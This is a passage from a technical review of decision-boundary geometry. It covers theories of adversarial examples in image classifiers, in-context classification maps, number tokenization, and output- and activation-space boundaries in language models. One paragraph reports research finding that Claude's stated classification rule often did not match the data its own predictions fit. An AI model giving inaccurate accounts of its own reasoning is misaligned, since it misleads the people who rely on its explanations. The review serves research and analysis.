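
Shamir and colleagues regard their account as compatible with non-robust features, which they associate with directions off the manifold. They also offer a geometric reading of the relabelling experiment. In the two-class case, the attack pushes every image across the boundary, and the new network bends its own boundary back to about where the old one was. Even so, the three explanations make some different predictions:

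| | Tilted boundary | Non-robust features | Dimpled manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape near an image | A sheet leaning into directions with little variation | Close wherever a small change carries information about the label | Nearly parallel to the manifold, with shallow dimples |
| Do the nearby directions help with new images? | No, if overfitting causes the tilt | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Distance where training images don't vary at all | Long | Long | Short |
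| Adversarial training | Removes the tilt | Removes weak features | Deepens the dimples |

The third row offers the cleanest test, and the low-frequency CIFAR-10 experiment of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues comes close to it. Their training images had no content in three quarters of the 3,072 dimensions, so those directions are perpendicular to any manifold that contains the images. If networks use such directions to fit their labels more easily, the boundary should have been close to the images in those directions. It moved farther away instead, and in the highest band 95% of the distances were above 5.05. This counts against the dimpled manifold model, taken literally. However, each search covered only a narrow band, and searching all the empty directions at once would be a stricter test.

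A defender of the dimpled manifold model could say that the boundary stays close to the images within the remaining quarter, in directions where the images vary a little. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) moves toward this view by distinguishing directions according to how much the data vary along them. But this version of the model is hard to distinguish from a tilted boundary.

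The effect of adversarial training is also evidence against dimples. Shamir and colleagues expect deeper dimples to make the boundary turn more sharply, but Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary was flatter after adversarial training. However, they measured curvature only at selected boundary points, and the sharpest turns could be at the rims of the dimples.

Paiton and colleagues found a nearby boundary in fifty perpendicular directions, which a single flat boundary could not produce, tilted or not. Either a network that uses many non-robust features or a tilted boundary that bends could explain this result.

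Recent work on adversarial training favours the feature account. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples largely to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness. Adversarial training changed superposition in those models and in a ResNet-18. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. On artificial data where the non-robust features were known in advance, the network dropped exactly those features.

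Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, find that adversarial attacks exploit both features of the data and accidents of training. They attack one network, then run the altered image through four others trained in the same way from different random seeds. If the four networks' outputs change about as much as they would between ordinary images of the two classes, the attack has probably used a feature of the data. If the outputs hardly change, they call the example a bug, meaning a flaw specific to the attacked network. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks when the changes to the images were small, and attacks that used features dominated when the changes were larger.

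Tests that randomly cropped, rotated, mirrored and recoloured the altered images support the distinction. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples constructed not to fool the other networks kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to their original label.

This matters for inferring features from distance, because boundary searches look for the smallest change that works, and small changes are the most likely to be bugs. But the test may overestimate the share of bugs among small changes. If all five networks use the same feature but their boundaries lie at slightly different distances, a change that only just crosses the attacked network's boundary may not reach the others, and the test would then count it as a bug. Crawford and colleagues ran the cropping and recolouring test with changes of up to 16 out of 255 per pixel value, which are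 large enough to avoid this problem, so that test doesn't establish whether small changes are bugs.

Researchers could compare several networks trained on separate samples of images by the direction from the same test image to each network's nearest boundary, instead of by their outputs. If the directions are similar, they probably reflect features of the data. If they differ, overfitting or chance is more likely, provided that the networks share an architecture and the search is reliable. Taking longer steps along each shared direction would then show whether the other networks change their labels slightly farther out or not at all.

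## Decision boundaries of language models

Text, unlike an image, can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a prompt can't contain anything halfway between two tokens. Two prompts that differ by one token may get different answers even if no prompt makes those answers tie exactly. If the decision boundary is defined as the set of exact ties, it may be empty.

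The number of possible labels is also a problem. A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text and repeats. With V tokens to choose from, there are Vᴺ possible outputs of length N, each of which counts as a label. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and handles sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, which gives about 10¹⁶⁹⁷⁹⁰ labels at the maximum length. Researchers have restricted the task to a one-word answer about numbers, compared whole outputs by sampling, or studied the network's internal activations, which are continuous.

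### Classifying points from examples in the prompt

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used it to have language models classify points in the plane. Their prompt lists pairs of numbers such as "64 24", each labeled "Foo" or "Bar", and ends with a new pair for the model to label. Repeating this for every point on a 50 × 50 grid takes 2,500 prompts and gives a map of the regions the model labels "Foo" and "Bar".

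The maps for open models are based on the logits of the two label tokens, so they show the pairwise boundary between those tokens. The maps for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo are based on the token that the model generated. If all coordinates are whole numbers below 100, as in the sample prompt, only 10,000 inputs are possible and the grid covers a quarter of them.

Every model produced broken, irregular regions when given 128 examples that a straight line could separate. The models included GPT-4o and Llama and Mistral models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Larger models were generally more accurate on new points, but their regions weren't clearly smoother. Llama-2-7B's regions stayed fragmented as the number of examples increased from 8 to 256. Zhao and colleagues judged smoothness by eye and gave no score for it, so they could have missed a moderate effect of model size or number of examples.

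The maps also depended on details that shouldn't matter. Shuffling the 32 examples changed the map for Llama-3-8B, and so did changing or swapping the label names. Storing the weights of Llama-2-7B in 4 bits instead of 8 flipped whole areas from one label to the other, mainly where both labels had a probability near 50%.

This last result suggests that the two logits are nearly equal over large areas. Suppose their difference grows by 0.05 for each unit of distance from the true line, and example order, digits and rounding together add an irregular error of up to 1. Wrong patches can then appear up to 20 units from the line on a map 100 units wide. If the difference grew by 0.5 per unit, the patches would stay within 2 units. A fragmented map is therefore compatible with a simple rule that has only a weak effect on the logits.

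Zhao and colleagues also report fragmented regions for six text-classification tasks, including sentiment and hate speech. But they reduced each text to two coordinates with t-SNE and put only those numbers in the prompt, not the text itself, so this is another test of classifying points in the plane.

### Numbers as tokens

The roughness might come from how the models represent numbers. The tokens for "64" and "65" are separate vocabulary entries, and a network has to learn that they stand for neighbouring values. Some models also split numbers into digits, but splitting can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3 and Mistral models both produced rough maps despite tokenizing numbers differently. According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), Llama-3 uses a single token for every one- or two-digit number tested, while Mistral needs an extra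 token for the second digit.

Cacioli found that the written form of a number affects its representation. In six models, he measured how far the hidden state moved from each number to the next. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step elsewhere, and there was no such jump around 15. The jump occurred even in Llama-3, which uses the same number of tokens for 9 and 10. This jump lies only at the edge of a map of two-digit numbers, so it can't explain patches in the middle. Jumps at every ten, such as from 39 to 40, could explain them, but Cacioli didn't test for such jumps.

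Four of the models that Cacioli tested, including instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3 and Mistral, named the larger of two numbers at least 99.9% of the time. The numbers in each pair differed by at least about 10%. These models evidently represent the size of numbers well enough to compare them, so a general failure to read numbers is unlikely.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on 1,000 artificial classification tasks with straight, circular or moon-shaped boundaries, and tested them on tasks with different settings. They also built versions with new input or output layers around a frozen network, and trained small transformers from scratch.

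| What they trained | How numbers enter the network | Boundary afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned only on the 128 examples from the prompt | As text | Still rough |
| Output head | As text | Still rough |
| Token embeddings | As text | Smoother |
| Attention layers | As text | Smoother |
| New output head on a frozen network | As text | Less smooth than with a new input layer |
| New input layer on a frozen network | As raw values | Smoother |
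| Small transformer from scratch | As raw values | Smooth |

The output head is a linear classifier that converts the last hidden state h into logits. Training the head alone leaves h unchanged. This training didn't smooth the boundary, so h probably doesn't contain a smooth rule that a linear function could read out, and the roughness must arise earlier in the network.

Training only the embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, leaves the layers that compare the examples unchanged. The smoother boundary suggests that these layers can already apply a smooth rule if numbers are encoded more suitably, which supports the explanation based on number encoding. But the embedding layer also contains the vectors for the instruction and label tokens, so training it could have had the same effect as finding a better prompt.

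Training the attention layers also smoothed the boundaries, even though the numbers still entered as the same tokens, so tokenization doesn't prevent smooth boundaries. Every successful method also taught the network what such tasks look like, so it is hard to tell whether the network became better at representing numbers or at inferring the rule. Training Llama-3-8B on straight boundaries alone also smoothed its maps for curved boundaries and for three or four labels, so the network didn't just memorise the shapes.

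A more direct test would keep the network fixed and write the same points with different numbers, for instance by adding 137 to every coordinate. If the patches moved relative to the examples, the digits would be the cause. If they didn't, the inferred rule would be a more likely cause.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published an exact repetition of this experiment on a current model. In the closest study, *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. For each of 20 two-dimensional classification tasks, they gave the model 60 labelled points and asked it to label a 20 × 20 grid. They compared its map with those of 252 configurations of standard classifiers.

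A Gaussian process, a method that gives nearby points similar labels, matched Claude best, agreeing on 91.6% of the grid. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the nearest example, agreed on 91.0%. Most disagreements with the Gaussian process were near boundaries or in ambiguous areas. The classifiers that best matched Qwen3-235B, a large open model, were also based on distance.

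These maps look much more orderly than the earlier ones, but the method tends to produce orderly maps. Garnelo and Czarnecki ran each grid ten times and took a majority vote, which removes most errors that vary from run to run. Each prompt also asked for 100 labels at once, so the model could keep its answers consistent, whereas Zhao and colleagues asked about each point separately. The results show that Claude infers a sensible rule from distances in the plane, but they do not show how rough a map made from 2,500 separate prompts would be.

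The rule that Claude describes is an unreliable guide to its decision boundary. In a separate test on the same 20 tasks, Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude for both its predictions and the rule behind them. The predictions largely matched the structure of the data in 10 tasks, but the stated rule matched it in only 6 of those 10.

The order also disappears when the inputs have more coordinates. Garnelo and Czarnecki used random linear combinations to spread the same two-dimensional data over up to 64 columns. The points still lay in a plane, and the standard classifiers did at least as well as before, but Claude's accuracy fell steeply. On ordinary tables of data, no standard classifier agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of predictions. A map of a model's decisions on inputs with two coordinates therefore reveals little about how the same model classifies inputs with many.

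They also rounded the numbers in ordinary tables to one, four or eight decimal places, which made no difference to accuracy. This is weak evidence about tokens, because Claude did poorly on those tables anyway and rounding changes the length of a number more than how a network represents it.

### Boundaries between whole outputs

To define a boundary for complete answers, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, treat every possible output sequence as a label. The probability of an output y after a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If y₁ and y₂ are the two most probable outputs, the decision potential of the prompt is

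Φ(x) = (log P(y₁|x) − log P(y₂|x))².

It is zero exactly where the top two outputs tie, so the boundary is the set of prompts with Φ = 0.

Suppose a model begins its answer with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. "Yes" has three equally likely endings and "No" has only one. Each "Yes" output then has probability 0.2, so the most probable output is the "No" one, at 0.4. The potential is (log 2)², or about 0.48. But if the model always picks the most probable next token, it answers "Yes". The boundary between whole outputs can therefore differ from the boundary where the model's actual answer changes.

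The example also contradicts Liang and colleagues' claim that temperature never changes which outputs rank highest. The model divides all the logits by the temperature before choosing each token. At a temperature of 0.25, each "Yes" output has a probability of about 0.28 and the "No" output has 0.16, so the order reverses. The claim is true for single tokens but not for longer outputs, because the model rescales the probabilities separately after each possible beginning.

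Computing Φ exactly would mean searching through all Vᴺ outputs. Liang and colleagues instead draw K outputs at random and use the two most probable ones among them. Their main theorem states that the error is at most

2R² √(log(4/δ) / (2K))

with a probability of at least 1 − δ, minus an allowance for missing the top outputs. R is the range of log-probabilities in the sample. The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random values strays from its expected value. The most probable output in a sample isn't an average, so the proof doesn't establish the bound.

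A second theorem is sounder. Let Δ be the true gap in log-probability between the top two outputs. If the sample contains the top output and at least one other output within η of the runner-up's log-probability, the error is at most η(2Δ + η). Let p be the probability of drawing the top output or of drawing one of these other outputs, whichever is smaller. About 3.7/p samples are then enough for a 95% chance of meeting this condition, or 370 samples if p is 0.01. For Llama-3.1-8B, with outputs averaging about 7,500 tokens, the top output had an average probability of 6 × 10⁻¹³, so a typical prompt would require about six trillion samples. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend comparing next tokens when outputs are long.

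In practice, each token is sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If one candidate for the first token has a probability of 0.92, the model always draws it, so no number of samples will find a runner-up that starts with a different token.

The main accuracy test used Llama-3.2-1B and treated the estimate from 20,000 samples as the true value, so it shows whether the estimates converge but not whether they converge to the correct value. With 10,000 samples, the error was below 64 about 90% of the time. Because Φ is a squared gap, an error of 64 could make one of two equally probable outputs appear e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable as the other. In a separate test with outputs of at most 256 tokens, there was almost no error, so the method may work well for short answers.

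Liang and colleagues also mapped the potential for harmful prompts before and after alignment, the training that teaches a model to refuse them. The potential was lower and more even afterwards, and they conclude that aligned models strongly favour refusal. But by their definition, a low potential means the top two outputs nearly tie. Both could be refusals in slightly different words, and the potential doesn't depend on whether an output is harmful.

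The comparison of the top two outputs supports this reading. Where the potential was below 0.1, the two texts differed by 15% on average, compared with 32% for all prompts with a potential below 10. The competing outputs therefore tend to be most alike for prompts nearest the boundary, and crossing it may often change a few words without changing the meaning. The maps were made by projecting the prompts with UMAP, which has much the same problems as t-SNE, and interpolating between them, so the shapes of the regions in the maps are not evidence about the boundary's shape.

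### Boundaries in activation space

Ties and distances are well defined again in the space of a network's activations. The geometry is simplest at the last layer, where the logit of token t is a linear function of the activations h, w_t·h + b_t. As in any linear classifier, the borders are flat and the regions convex. The roughness in the maps of Zhao and colleagues therefore comes from the irregular way h depends on the prompt.

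Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, studied how often hidden states come close to these borders by measuring the margin, the difference between the two highest logits, in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. His theory predicts that the share of states with a margin below ε is proportional to ε when ε is small, and the measurements fit this closely. But almost any smoothly distributed quantity behaves this way if values near zero are neither absent nor unusually dense, so the fit is weak evidence for Mabrok's proposal that hidden states lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface.

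Brett (2026), in *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds*, measured the margin, the difference between the top two tokens' scores, at 256,577 positions in Wikipedia text for Qwen3.5-4B. The median was 1.03, which makes the top token about 2.8 times as probable as the runner-up. The margin was below 0.5 at 30% of positions, compared with 40% to 51% in Mabrok's smaller models. The distance from a hidden state to the border between tokens i and j is the margin divided by |w_i − w_j|. Both studies report margins rather than distances, so they don't establish that hidden states lie farther from the boundary in the larger model.

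Brett's measurements also show that low numerical precision blurs the boundary. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format the model normally runs in, the margins took only 223 different values. Repeating the final multiplication in 32 bits gave 238,399. At 5% of positions the margin was below 0.065, which is about one rounding step for larger logits, so rounding can make two slightly different top logits equal.

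Brief training can move hidden states away from the decision boundaries. Brett trained the model for 200 steps on the ordinary next-token objective plus a term that rewards separation between the leading tokens. In one setting, the median margin rose by 28% and average scores on six benchmarks stayed the same. But he measured the margins on the training text and did not include a comparison run without the added term, so some of the gain may come from the model learning that text.

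Earlier in the network, the borders needn't be flat. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) studies the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its result. The experiments shift the activations after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's values to another's and measure how the model's output changes. In trained models, the output barely changes over long stretches and then changes sharply. These transitions become sharper with more training and in larger models, and networks with random weights don't have them. The pattern resembles the magnification near boundaries that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found in image classifiers.

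A straight line between two prompts' activations typically crossed only one such edge, while hundreds or thousands of the network's internal gates switched sign along the way. As in ReLU classifiers, most of the small-scale changes in a network's computation evidently have little to do with where its answer changes. But the points along the line are blends of the two prompts' activations, and usually no text would produce them. The sharp edges lie in the space around real activations, and a user who can only change the text may never produce activations close to one.
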